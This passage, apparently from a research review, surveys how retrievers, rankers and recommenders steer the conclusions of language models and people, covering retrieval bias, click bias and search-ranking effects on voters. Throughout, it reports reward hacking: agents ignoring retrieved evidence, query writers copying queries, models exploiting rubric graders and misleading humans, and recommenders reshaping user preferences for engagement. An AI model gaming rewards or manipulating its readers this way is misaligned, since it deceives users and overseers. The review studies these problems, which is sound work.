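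Agents shape the selection rule through the queries they write, and their rewards have similar gaps. The reward in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) combines a language model's verdict on the final answer with penalties for inefficient searching and a term for format. *SIGHT* (2026) describes a reward that gives partial credit for a wrong answer if the evidence the agent extracted contains the reference answer. An agent can also earn full marks without using its evidence. According to *MedAgent-R1* (2026), rewarding only the final answer creates a shortcut in which the model retrieves evidence, ignores it and guesses from memory. *HERALD* (2026) points out that when a reward adds up several parts, a correct answer can make up for a broken retrieval record.

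Models trained to write search queries show most clearly how a retrieval reward can produce behaviour that nobody specified. In *DeepRetrieval*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to rewrite queries and rewarded it based on the search results. For factual questions, the reward was higher when a document containing the answer ranked nearer the top. The model put its own guesses at the answer into 41.5% of its queries on TriviaQA, but only 4.6% on SQuAD, where guessing helped little. Removing the guesses significantly reduced performance on TriviaQA.

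Putting a guessed answer into the query is an effective way to find a document that contains a known answer, but a poor way to check a belief, because a query with a wrong guess tends to return documents that mention that guess. Larger models such as GPT-4o also put guesses into queries without this training, so the reward isn't the only source of the habit. In *SAGE* (2025), query writers earned a high reward even more easily by copying the user's query unchanged, since the retriever already did well with it, until the researchers added a penalty for copying.

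### Scoring better by changing the users

A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the second route auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes. Such a shift isn't always harmful, since a collision alarm that works well also changes the data it receives.

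The paper distinguishes having an incentive from acting on it. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score. It is hidden if the learning method wouldn't pick up that behaviour even with ample capacity and training, and revealed if it would. Two small tests show that the choice of learning method affects whether an incentive is revealed.

In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them increases the error now but makes the other number perfectly predictable at the next step. In the other test, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by one point. Always cooperating therefore averages 0 per round, while always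 defecting averages −½. The researchers trained the program only on its immediate reward, so they intended it to defect and ignore future rounds.

Plain learning methods almost always behaved as intended. The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, even though the individual learners' reward stayed the same. Population-based training runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that has been cooperating benefits from its own earlier moves, so it scores well when the program compares learners, and the copying spreads its behaviour. Large populations and frequent comparisons made this more common.

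Cooperation can also arise without an outer round of selection. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five such runs. The program usually repeated its previous move, so cooperating coincided with good scores, and the method credited the current move for scores the previous one had produced.

The researchers then moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from its investments. This "context swapping" brought the results of both tests back close to normal, although the program still cooperated up to 20% of the time with ten learners and a comparison at every step.

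Their third experiment simulated a news service. Showing a type of article increased users' interest in it, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. Some shift was therefore certain, so the researchers tested whether population-based training increased it. With this method, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. At equal accuracy, the extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit their influence on users. Context swapping did not work in this experiment.

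Krueger and colleagues list search results among the real systems where the problem could arise. A ranker that serves a search agent takes queries as input, and the agent writes each new query after reading earlier results. In the *Agentic-R* training loop, the retriever also shapes the agent, which then writes the retriever's next training queries. Training doesn't reward the retriever for improving the agent, because the agent stays fixed while the retriever trains. However, a developer who tries several complete systems and keeps the best adds an outer round of selection, much like population-based training, in which the long-term effects do count.

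### Estimating the shift before deployment

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed predicting how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. A neural network learns from records of what a service showed people and what they chose. It infers how their preferences changed, then simulates how they would change under a different recommender.

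A forecast alone doesn't reveal which changes are bad. The researchers therefore judged each recommended item three times: by the user's current preferences, by the preferences the user started with, and by those the user would have developed under random recommendations, which they call "natural" preferences. Their training objective is the expected value of

engagement(current) + ν₁ × engagement(initial) + ν₂ × engagement(natural)

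where ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of the two safeguards. A recommender that gains engagement by remaking its users scores well on the current preferences and badly on the others.

All the results come from simulated users. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over ten steps. The table gives total scores when the system had access to the simulated users' true behaviour.

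| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with safeguards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users to a region of preferences where their choices were more predictable. Judged by the users' original tastes, what it showed them had slightly negative value. The recommender that optimized only for immediate engagement caused a milder version of the same shift, so a short horizon alone didn't prevent it. The safeguarded system kept most of its advantage when the researchers trained it on the network's forecasts instead of the true behaviour.

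These numbers don't measure how large such shifts are in practice. Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that the system would benefit from shifting users' preferences, and they say this won't always be true in real settings. Their method also depends on an assumption about how people choose between items. One part of the method would be easier to apply to language models, because a researcher can rerun the same model with randomly chosen documents and see what it would have concluded.

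### Is "optimizer" only another word for bias?

A sceptic can reply that a similarity function has no goal, because it would stay the same whatever its readers concluded. On this view, a retriever that favours op-eds over research summaries is biased, and saying that it "steers" its readers implies a purpose without adding any facts.

For a fixed scorer, this is largely right. Researchers can measure and describe its slant without mentioning optimization, and the word "steering", as defined earlier, doesn't imply a purpose. Still, a fixed scorer can become the target of someone else's optimization. Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *RLRF*, trained language models to rewrite documents so that they would rank higher, using only the order in which a ranker placed earlier versions. The ranker had no goal, but its formula determined what the models learned to write. The trained models consistently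 beat models given only instructions and examples of past rankings, including under rankers not used in training.

If the slant of a ranker trained on outcomes is simply a bias, a developer can measure it once and correct for it. But if the ranker is an optimizer, its slant should move towards whatever the metric rewards, grow as training continues, and come to depend on the particular reader's weaknesses.

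The best-supported claim is that a retriever learns to select documents that improve the metric it is trained on. Shi and colleagues trained a retriever on a language model's predictions, and it then found documents that improved those predictions. Liu and colleagues got a similar result when they trained on correct answers. Kim and colleagues trained politically slanted retrievers, which shifted answers in the intended direction. But none of these researchers trained a retriever on an ordinary reward and then checked whether it had become politically or factually slanted as a by-product.

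Evidence from a related kind of system supports the idea that exploitation grows with training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models trained to write answers that a language model grades against a list of criteria. Early in training on medical questions with a weak grader, a panel of stronger models rejected about 39% of the criteria that the grader newly credited. By the end, that share had risen by about 25 percentage points, and this happened in models of three sizes. A stronger grader reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In this setup, the grader is the reader that the trained model learns to exploit. However, that model writes its text freely, while a ranker can only choose among existing documents, which may leave it less room to exploit its reader. None of the work described here measures how a ranker's exploitation changes over training.

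The closest test of whether selection exploits a reader's weaknesses is *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019). In it, agents pick sentences from a passage to persuade a "judge" model of an assigned answer, right or wrong. In one example, two people discuss the next 50 years, and the judge is asked what they are talking about. Three agents each picked a sentence to support a different answer: computers in the future, people's imagination, or possible changes in the future. Only the last is correct, but the judge chose each agent's answer with more than 99% confidence when given only that agent's sentence.

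Much of this evidence also persuaded other readers. On one set of school exam questions, people chose a given wrong answer 16% of the time without a sentence to read, and 31% of the time after reading the sentence the best agent had picked to support it. Correct answers were still easier to support, rising from 53% to 75%. But every agent was most convincing to the model it had trained on or searched against. Agents that tested each sentence directly on the judge also persuaded people less often than agents that had learned to predict the judge's reactions. Perez and colleagues suggest that direct testing sometimes finds sentences that sway the judge for reasons people wouldn't accept.

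That is some evidence of exploitation, though the judges were versions of BERT and simpler word-matching programs, all far weaker than current models, and the researchers had told the agents which answer to support. It is unclear whether the newer retrievers exploit their agents. The *Agentic-R* retriever beat its nearest rival by 3.2 points with the agent it trained alongside and by about 2 points with two other agents. The gain may be larger with its own agent because the retriever finds what that agent can use, or because it has learned that agent's quirks. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations. A test would need questions where the rewarded answer is not the true one, for example because some of the reference answers are wrong.

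### Earlier statements of the idea

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have discussed for years how selecting what readers see can influence them, mostly where the readers are people. Carroll and colleagues credit the point about recommenders' incentives to several earlier papers, including one from 2017 by Albanie and others on social network algorithms as "unknowable manipulators". Evans and Kasirzadeh called it "user tampering" in 2021. Sparr's 2022 thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, describes Evans and Kasirzadeh's finding that a simple learning program will tamper with simulated users' preferences if seeing opposing views polarises those users. The thesis itself covers deliberate manipulation, using rewards designed to push simulated users' political beliefs in a chosen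 direction.

Research on oversight has also come close. Perez and colleagues connect their agents to AI safety via debate, a 2018 proposal in which AI systems argue for different answers before a judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models supported wrong answers with cherry-picked fragments of a passage, which caused trouble even for people who could check the passage.

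Search engineers treat influence over a language model as a design goal. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) recommends guiding selection "towards documents favored by the LLM" and calls this preference alignment. *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) trains a selector to choose evidence that lets a fixed language model succeed at a set rate, so that the questions are neither too easy nor too hard. The same method could train a selector to target any measurable property of the answers.

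Alignment researchers have studied the incentive to change a human audience, and search engineers have built rankers that learn from a language model's responses. The missing experiment would combine the two by training a ranker on a language model's answers and measuring what happens to that model's conclusions on questions the reward didn't cover.

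## What relevance scoring favours

Developers train most retrievers to find relevant documents, with no reward for the answers a reader model later produces. Besides relevance, the resulting scores vary with the politics and dialect of the question and with the length, wording and authorship of the document.

### Queries that lean left or right

Tang and colleagues used 1,000 news stories to build 3,723 pairs of queries like the minimum wage pair described earlier. The language model GPT-5-mini read a centrist article about each story and listed the angles it covered, such as fairness or economics. It then wrote a pair of queries for each angle, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. The researchers ran the queries through BM25 and five dense retrievers, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Each retriever searched the balanced collection described earlier, excluding the article used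 to write the query.

As before, the lean of a result list is the number of right-leaning articles minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by the length of the list, which is 10 here. The own-lean gap is the lean of the right query's results minus the lean of the left query's results. It is 0 if the query's politics have no effect on the results, and 2 if each query gets articles only from its own side.

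The average gap ranged from 0.023 to 0.045 across the six retrievers and was statistically significant for all of them. Swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one changes the lean of ten results by 0.2, so these gaps amount to about one swap in every four to nine pairs of queries. BM25 and the OpenAI model had gaps almost twice as large as the others. Many of the ten results were about other stories, which diluted the effect. When the researchers counted only articles that two language models judged to be on topic, the gaps rose to between 0.06 and 0.09.

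Real questions produced larger gaps. The researchers collected 2,552 questions from the Reddit forums AskALiberal and AskConservatives, and two language models inferred each writer's politics from the text below the question. Counting only relevant articles, the gaps ranged from 0.069 to 0.195. This comparison is less controlled because liberals and conservatives ask about different subjects. It also rests on few articles per question, since only 40% of the lists contained any relevant ones, typically two.

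A retriever could produce such gaps just by matching partisan vocabulary. To check, the researchers scored how typical each query's words were of one side, and estimated the gap that would remain if the two sides didn't differ on that score. For the matched pairs, the remaining gap was between 0.018 and 0.038. On Reddit, two of the five dense retrievers had no detectable gap left. The researchers could also use a simple classifier to predict a query's political lean from its embedding, so the embeddings contain political information that dense retrievers could match on, though this doesn't prove they use it.

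In the earlier example of a ranker that only leans towards one side, favouring that side by a factor (w) of 2 misled a naive reader, while a factor of 1.2 only slowed the reader's learning. In a balanced pool of left- and right-leaning articles, a gap of 0.045 corresponds to a w of about 1.05, and the largest Reddit gap to about 1.2. A single search with this much own-lean tendency would rarely make the weaker side of a debate look like the stronger one, unless the two were already close.

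### Is matching the asker's framing an error?

The left-leaning minimum wage query mentions people lifted out of poverty, and the right-leaning one mentions jobs eliminated. An article about job losses matches the right-leaning query better, and a retriever that returned identical lists for both would be ignoring part of what the user typed. Tang and colleagues accept that any system based on similarity should show some sensitivity of this kind, and that tailoring results to a user isn't harmful in itself. They worry that results which systematically confirm the user's views could add to polarization.

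Favouring results that share the query's framing is easier to call an error when the question has a factual answer. Whether the official estimate predicts 500,000 lost jobs, for example, doesn't depend on who is asking. Such results suit someone collecting arguments for one side, but they give someone checking the framing slightly less of the material that could correct it. Both people may type exactly the same words, and a relevance score based on those words would be the same for both.

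Search agents are more like the second person, since their task is usually to find out what is true. But they write their own queries, and the query-writing models described earlier often include guesses at the answer. If an agent searches for "job losses from minimum wage rises", the results may lean towards that guess. The agent then writes its next query after reading them, so this bias could grow over several rounds. Tang and colleagues tested single searches, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

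### Health questions in African American Language

The same researchers tested dialect with 112,165 questions that patients had asked doctors online. Each retriever had to find the doctor's original reply among all the replies. The score for a question is 1/r, where r is the original reply's rank, so a reply ranked first scores 1 and one ranked second scores 0.5.

The researchers took 4,999 questions in what they call White Mainstream English and used software to add features of African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. Average scores fell with all six retrievers, by 0.023 to 0.051. A score would fall by 0.05 if the right reply slipped from first place to second for one question in ten. Some of the drop comes from clumsy rewriting, since the software also produced phrases that aren't features of the dialect, such as "for me gum" in place of "my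 gum".

The 647 real questions that a classifier identified as African American Language scored 0.034 to 0.091 lower than a sample of 659 others, and the difference was significant for five of the six retrievers. But the two groups of patients asked about different things. "Periods" and "baby" were among the most distinctive words in the African American Language group, so some of the gap may reflect harder or vaguer medical questions.

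A translation test helps separate the effect of dialect from the effect of what the patients asked. When GPT-5-mini translated the 647 questions into White Mainstream English, scores rose by 0.023 to 0.044 with three retrievers, including BM25, but didn't detectably change with the other three, including OpenAI's. Unless the translations lost medical details, dialect itself seems to have little effect on the other three's scores for real questions, and most of their gap must come from what the patients asked.

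### The answer a retriever expects

Dense retrievers are usually built from language models that have already learned many facts. When a query asks for one of these facts, the learned answer can influence the relevance score. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested this in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* with pairs of sentences that differ in one word. For a question about the citizenship of Mukul Roy, an Indian politician, one sentence gives his country as India and the other as Bulgaria. Both address the question, so a retriever that scored only whether the subject and relation matched would not favour either.

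Eight retrievers ranked the sentence with the expected answer higher in 62.5% to 94.6% of cases, where 50% would mean no preference. The highest figure came from the largest and newest model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The more strongly a model expected an answer, the more its score favoured the matching sentence. In a harder version, the expected answer appeared in a sentence about something else, such as Roy's death in India. The retrievers still ranked that sentence above the one about Bulgarian citizenship in 36.6% to 65.0% of cases.

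Favouring India over Bulgaria here mostly means favouring the truth, and the researchers chose only examples where the model predicted the standard answer. A further test, more relevant to disputed questions, used questions with several correct answers and searched ordinary passages instead of invented sentences. All the retrievers tested tended to rank evidence for answers that the model could easily predict above evidence for equally correct answers that it could not. Avigad and colleagues suggest that a search about a medical condition might therefore favour its best-known treatment, and that a retriever might keep returning an outdated answer.

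### Source bias

A retriever has source bias if it prefers machine-written text to human-written text of similar meaning. To measure it, researchers ask a language model to rewrite each human passage without changing the meaning, mix both versions into one collection and run ordinary queries. They then score the ranking twice with NDCG, a standard measure that is higher when correct documents are nearer the top. One score counts only the human versions as correct, and the other only the machine versions. The usual summary is

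Relative Δ = (human score − machine score) / average of the two × 100%

It ranges from −200% to 200%, and negative values mean that the machine versions rank higher.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, first repeated earlier findings with four established retrievers. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the retriever Contriever put the correct human passage first for 24% of queries and its machine version first for 31%, a Relative Δ of −25.5%. (The formula in their paper divides by the sum of the two scores, but their figures correspond to dividing by the average, as above.) Across the four retrievers and two datasets, Relative Δ ranged from −7.1% to −51.8% for first place. For the top five places it ranged from −2.4% to −20.5%, partly because both versions of a passage often fit into the top five. A reader model that gets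 several passages is therefore less exposed to this bias than one that gets only the first.

These retrievers had all learned from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared 13 retrievers on 14 datasets in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. They measured each retriever's preference by subtracting the share of machine-written passages in its top five results from the share of human-written ones, giving more weight to higher ranks. Five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on every dataset, by between 0.01 and 0.34 out of a possible 1. Results were mixed for retrievers trained without labels and for general-purpose embedding models, which learn from more varied data. One of the embedding models, BCE, favoured human text on 12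 of the 14 datasets.

### Predictable text or training data?

Machine-written text is usually more predictable than human text, and one explanation of source bias is that retrievers reward predictability. The standard measure is perplexity. For a text of n words,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(word | words before it) )

If a language model gave every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Lower values mean more predictable text.

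Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argued for this explanation in *Perplexity-Trap*. They had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity, and the retriever ANCE gave that text higher relevance scores. The correlation between perplexity and relevance score was stronger than −0.8 on each of three datasets.

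They then estimated the causal effect of perplexity on relevance scores with a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a passage's perplexity from whether a person or a machine wrote it, and the second predicts the relevance score from that predicted perplexity. Lower perplexity went with a higher score in 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, and 10 of the 18 estimates were statistically significant.

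This regression can't show that perplexity is the cause. Since authorship has only two values, the result is the average difference in score between the human and machine versions, divided by their average difference in perplexity. It is negative whenever machine text scores higher and has lower perplexity, whatever the reason for the higher score. The method works only if rewriting affects the score through perplexity alone, but rewriting also changes a passage's length, vocabulary and tone.

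Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Many retrievers begin as models that learn to fill in missing words, and developers then fine-tune them for search. Let L₁ be the loss for predicting words, L₂ the loss for retrieval, which is lower when the relevance score is higher, and e the embeddings of a document's words. Under certain assumptions,

∂L₂/∂e = K ⊙ ∂L₁/∂e

where all the entries of K are positive and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A small change that makes every word of a document more predictable therefore also raises its relevance score. The assumptions are strong. One is that the averaged embeddings of a query and a relevant document point in exactly the same direction, and another is that fine-tuning leaves the link between embeddings and words intact.

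If the preference came from this early training, later training should not easily reverse it. Xion and Nejdl tested this by fine-tuning copies of four retrievers, all initially trained without labels, on different data. One dataset, NQ320K, pairs real questions with Wikipedia passages, and they used both the human-written passages and versions rewritten by Llama 2. The table shows Relative Δ for first place on NQ320K.

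| Retriever | Before fine-tuning | After MS MARCO | After human-written NQ320K | After machine-written NQ320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +17.7% | −22.6% | +96.4% | −49.7% |
| E5 | +51.0% | −17.2% | +43.7% | −5.7% |
| AugTriever (TQGen+) | −95.6% | +7.4% | +46.4% | +16.1% |
| AugTriever (All) | −91.3% | −5.3% | +32.6% | −3.6% |

The last two columns best distinguish between the explanations because the starting model, the training method and the meaning of the passages are the same in both, and only the wording differs. After training on human passages, all four retrievers favoured human text. Compared with that, training on the machine versions shifted all four towards machine text, and the same happened on SciFact. If retrievers always scored predictable text higher, Contriever should have favoured the machine versions in both cases.

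Xion and Nejdl also measured perplexity with each retriever's own network. The more predictable version of a passage scored higher about half the time, as it would by chance, and only 42.2% of the time for Contriever on SciFact. If low perplexity drove the score, the more predictable version should usually have scored higher.

The experiment has weaknesses. NQ320K supplied both the training passages and the test collection, so the retrievers may have learned to recognise particular passages as well as a style of writing. The results after fine-tuning on MS MARCO are also less consistent than the paper's summary suggests, since both AugTriever models moved towards human text on NQ320K. On SciFact, the same fine-tuning damaged these two models so badly that they ranked the correct human passage first for only 3% of queries. Contriever gives the clearest evidence, because the researchers used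 its standard public version.

Huang and colleagues trace retrievers' bias towards machine-written text to the relevance labels in MS MARCO, a collection of passages written by people. The passages that people had marked as relevant were more predictable than the rest and used slightly rarer words. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to recognise the style of relevant passages will also score machine text somewhat higher. In the retrievers' internal representations, the average change from an irrelevant passage to a relevant one pointed in a similar direction to the change from a human passage to its machine version.

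To test this, they trained retrievers on MS MARCO with three different sets of wrong answers. In the first set, every wrong answer was a passage marked as relevant to some other query, so the retriever couldn't use the style of relevant passages to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its preference for machine text averaged only 0.023. Adding one similar but unmarked passage per query, as is usual, raised the preference to 0.097, and using only unmarked passages raised it to 0.109. The retriever with the weakest preference was also less accurate.

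On this account, perplexity could still be one of the traits that labels teach a retriever to reward, but it can't be a large part of the score. Across 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, the correlation between perplexity and score was at most 0.033 in size, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation. Huang and colleagues describe relevance labels as a plausible contributor to source bias, not its only cause. Neither 2026 paper explains why training on human-written NQ320K favoured human text so strongly while SciFact gave mixed results. Most of this evidence comes from text that Llama 2 rewrote, and the writing of current models may differ from human writing in other ways.

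### Short documents, early answers and exact words

Many retrievers strongly favour short documents, and machine rewrites are often shorter than the originals. Length doesn't explain source bias, though, because retrievers trained on relevance labels still preferred machine passages after Huang and colleagues had made them longer than the originals. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) measured the preference for short documents and several other preferences, using 250 factual questions and pairs of documents that differed in one property. Most of the dense retrievers it tested are now old.

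In one pair, both documents began with a sentence stating that "Lost Verizon" is an episode of The Simpsons. One ended there, and the other went on to describe the plot. Asked which series the episode belongs to, the retrievers scored the single sentence higher, although the longer document gave the same answer. They also scored a document higher when the answer came at the beginning than when the same sentence came at the end. (Where a document stands in the reader model's input is a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

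Compressing a document into one vector helps explain the preference for short texts. Suppose a sentence that answers the query has the same vector as the query, (1, 0), and every unrelated sentence has the vector (0, 1). The answering sentence alone has a cosine similarity of 1 with the query. Averaging it with one unrelated sentence lowers the similarity to 0.71, and averaging it with three lowers it to 0.32. BM25's length penalty, by contrast, is explicit and adjustable. Splitting documents into chunks of equal length reduces the problem, but averaging still dilutes the relevant content in a chunk that covers several subjects.

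Exact matches still raised scores, even though dense retrieval is meant not to depend on exact wording. When a query used a short form of a name, documents with the same short form scored higher than documents with the full name. Repeating the name also raised the score, but this effect was weaker than those of length, position and exact wording.

Fayyaz and colleagues then tested these preferences together. For a question about who published the video game Assassin's Creed Unity, one document repeated the game's name and mentioned its mixed reviews, but didn't name the publisher. The other contained the answer, surrounded by eight unrelated sentences about a Nigerian town. Across the 250 questions, the dense retrievers picked the document with the answer in at most 8% of cases. The 8% came from ReasonIR-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, so size didn't solve the problem. The test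 shows how badly a retriever can fail, but it doesn't measure how often retrievers fail in practice, because few real documents bury an answer this way.

GPT-4o, the reader model, answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when given the document with the answer. When given the one without it, GPT-4o was slightly less accurate than with no document at all. Accuracy fell further when the researchers added a false answer to the document that retrievers preferred.

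### Which preferences could change a conclusion

A retriever's preference tilts a conclusion only if the property it favours is more common on one side of the question. Own-lean tendency meets this condition directly, because the property is the side itself. A preference for the expected answer also meets it if the retriever's underlying model rates one side's view as most likely. That preference may be harder to avoid, because rewording a query neutrally removes the asker's lean but doesn't change which answer the model rates as most likely.

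Preferences for length, position and exact words have no fixed political or factual direction. Suppose a retriever is twice as likely to pick a short document as a long one. If short documents are equally common on both sides of a question, the balance doesn't change. If 60% of the supporting documents are short but only 40% of the opposing ones are, the retriever is 1.6/1.4, or 1.14, times as likely to pick a supporting document as an opposing one. Here, even a strong preference for short documents produces only a mild slant, about as large as the own-lean tendency in real questions.

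In searches about the minimum wage, short opinion pieces may compete with long studies that leave their qualifications to the end. A preference for short texts and early answers would then favour confident claims over careful ones, on either side. Exact matching can slant results more directly when the two sides use different words, such as "job losses" and "lower employment growth". Source bias would also slant results if machine-written documents supported one side more often than human-written ones do, but not if the choice were between two versions of the same passage.

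The dialect gap mainly lowers quality, since nothing suggests that the documents returned for questions in African American Language support a different conclusion. Returning a document that repeats a name without answering the question also mainly lowers quality. Such failures can still affect the answer to a disputed question, because a model without useful documents relies on what it learned in training. The Llama model in the earlier political tests leaned further left without documents than with them.

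## Ranking by clicks and engagement, and its effects on people

Paying experts to judge relevance is expensive, and for many collections, such as a company's internal files, it is impractical. Developers can use clicks instead, which are cheap, arrive constantly, and come from the people who typed the queries. They can treat each clicked document as relevant, making it the d⁺ in the training loss described earlier. But people can only click on what the ranker shows them, and they mostly click near the top, so a ranker trained on clicks learns partly from its own past rankings.

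### How clicks become training labels

*America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), testimony to a US Senate committee, reprints a 2015 paper by Epstein and Ronald Robertson. The paper cites an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine, in which the first result received 32.5% of the clicks, the second 17.6% and the first page as a whole 91.5%. Higher results deserve some of this advantage, since a good ranker puts better documents higher. However, the last result on the first page received 2.4 times as many clicks as the first result on the second page, which most people never opened. Relevance can explain little of this difference, because the two results are adjacent in the ranking.

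Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, separate attention from relevance with a simple model:

P(click at rank r) = P(user examines rank r) × P(user clicks, having examined it)

In the simplest version, users click every result they examine that is relevant to them. Suppose users examine the top result in 80% of searches and the second in 40%. An op-ed on the minimum wage is relevant to 40% of users, and a research summary is relevant to 60%.

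| Order | Clicks on the op-ed per 1,000 searches | Clicks on the summary per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Op-ed first | 320 | 240 |
| Summary first | 160 | 480 |

Whichever document starts on top gets more clicks. If the developer retrains the ranker on raw click counts, an op-ed that started above a summary will stay there, even if more people want the summary. Each new month of clicks will seem to confirm the order.

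A developer could instead treat a click on the second result as evidence that it is better than the first, which the user skipped. Joachims and colleagues point out that this method can only produce preferences that contradict the current order. Without further safeguards, training tends to reverse the ranking.

Their solution is to divide each click by the probability that a user examined its position. With the op-ed on top, its 320 clicks count as 320/0.8, or 400, and the summary's 240 clicks count as 240/0.4, or 600, which are the true proportions. The method works because a relevant document in a position examined with probability p gets a click with probability p, and each click counts as 1/p, so the effect of position cancels out on average.

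The developer still has to estimate the probabilities by running a small experiment that moves lower results to the top at random. In the example, the summary gets 480 clicks in first place and 240 in second, so people examine second place half as often. Joachims and colleagues tried the method on a working search engine, and it substantially improved the results.

The correction works only if users have some chance of examining every relevant document. A document that never appears in the results gets no clicks, so there is nothing to reweight. Even when the correction works, the labels still reflect users' own idea of relevance. If users prefer articles that agree with them, the corrected labels will measure that preference more accurately.

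Epstein and Robertson suggest that rankings and people's opinions may also reinforce each other. If high rankings win supporters for a candidate, and rankings depend partly on popularity, the new supporters will push the candidate's pages even higher. They call this a "digital bandwagon effect". It would be a case of the auto-induced distributional shift discussed earlier. They describe their mathematical model of the effect as highly conjectural, and their experiments tested only whether rankings change opinions.

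### Reordering search results for voters

The five experiments involved 4,556 undecided voters. Participants said whom they would vote for, researched the candidates on a mock search engine and then answered again. In the four American experiments, participants had up to 15 minutes to search 30 real results about the 2010 Australian election, spread over five pages. Every group could open the same results, but one saw those that favoured Julia Gillard first, another saw those that favoured Tony Abbott first, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. The fifth experiment took place in India during the 2014 national election, with no control group. Its three groups saw rankings that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi.

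The main measure is the increase in supporters,

(x′ − x) / x

where x is the number of people who preferred the candidate favoured by their ranking before the search, and x′ is the number afterwards. The last column of the table uses the same vote counts to show the net gain as a share of everyone who saw a slanted ranking.

| Experiment | Participants | Increase in supporters | Net gain as a share of participants |
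|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego 1 | 102 | 48.4% | 22% |
| San Diego 2 | 102 | 63.3% | 28% |
| San Diego 3 | 102 | 36.7% | 16% |
| Online, all US states | 2,100 | 37.1% | 19% |
| India | 2,150 | 10.6% | 4% |

Epstein and Robertson summarise their results as shifts of "20% or more". Their Indian result reaches 19.8% only after they exclude 56 people who moved against the ranking they were shown, and excluding people for that reason is bound to make the effect look larger.

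Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that the measure adds up all the candidates' gains, although a real manipulator would favour only one. The measure also adds up their initial supporters, so it is a fair average of how much each candidate's support grew. But it is easy to misread as the share of voters who changed their minds, when it is about two times that share with two candidates and three times with three. Zweig calculates that in India the favoured candidates gained only 2% to 4% of the voters in their groups. She also criticises the widely quoted figure of 80%, which describes one subgroup, moderate Republicans in the online experiment. Anyone who checks many subgroups will find a few extreme numbers by chance.

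The online experiment still shows a large effect when measured more simply. Before searching, 45% of both groups given slanted rankings preferred Gillard. Afterwards, 70% of those who saw her pages first preferred her, compared with 33% of those who saw Abbott's first and 54% of the control group.

Everyone in this experiment had access to the same pages, but the order mattered so much because participants searched for only about five minutes on average and, like most people, concentrated on the top results. Many therefore read mainly one side, so ranking pages low had much the same effect as leaving them out.

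Trust in high-ranked results may also contribute to the effect. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper from the same line of research, attributes the effect to habit. Most searches are for simple facts, and the correct answer is usually at the top, so people learn to believe top results. In another experiment that Epstein describes, the researchers weakened this habit by placing the answers to simple questions at random positions in the results, and slanted political results then had less influence. The five original experiments can't separate the effect of reading different pages from the effect of trusting high ranks.

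The setting probably exaggerated the effect. Most of the Americans knew almost nothing about the Australian candidates and had no other source of information during the experiment. In the online experiment, support for the favoured candidate grew by 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates but by only 19.3% among those who knew more. The Indian voters knew their candidates well and were in the middle of a real campaign, and their preferences shifted much less. The search rankings were also extremely slanted, with nearly every result on the first page favouring one side.

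Participants gave their final answers right after a single search, and Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect might not last. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce larger shifts, and *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* extends the research beyond elections. Much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers using similar methods.

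### Warnings and alternating results

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested ways to weaken the effect. They recruited 3,600 people, mostly Americans, and used 30 real pages about the 2015 British election. Without a warning, support for the favoured candidate rose by 39.0%. A banner stating that the rankings favoured a named candidate cut the rise to 22.1%. Adding a label beside each result to show which candidate it favoured cut the rise to 13.8%.

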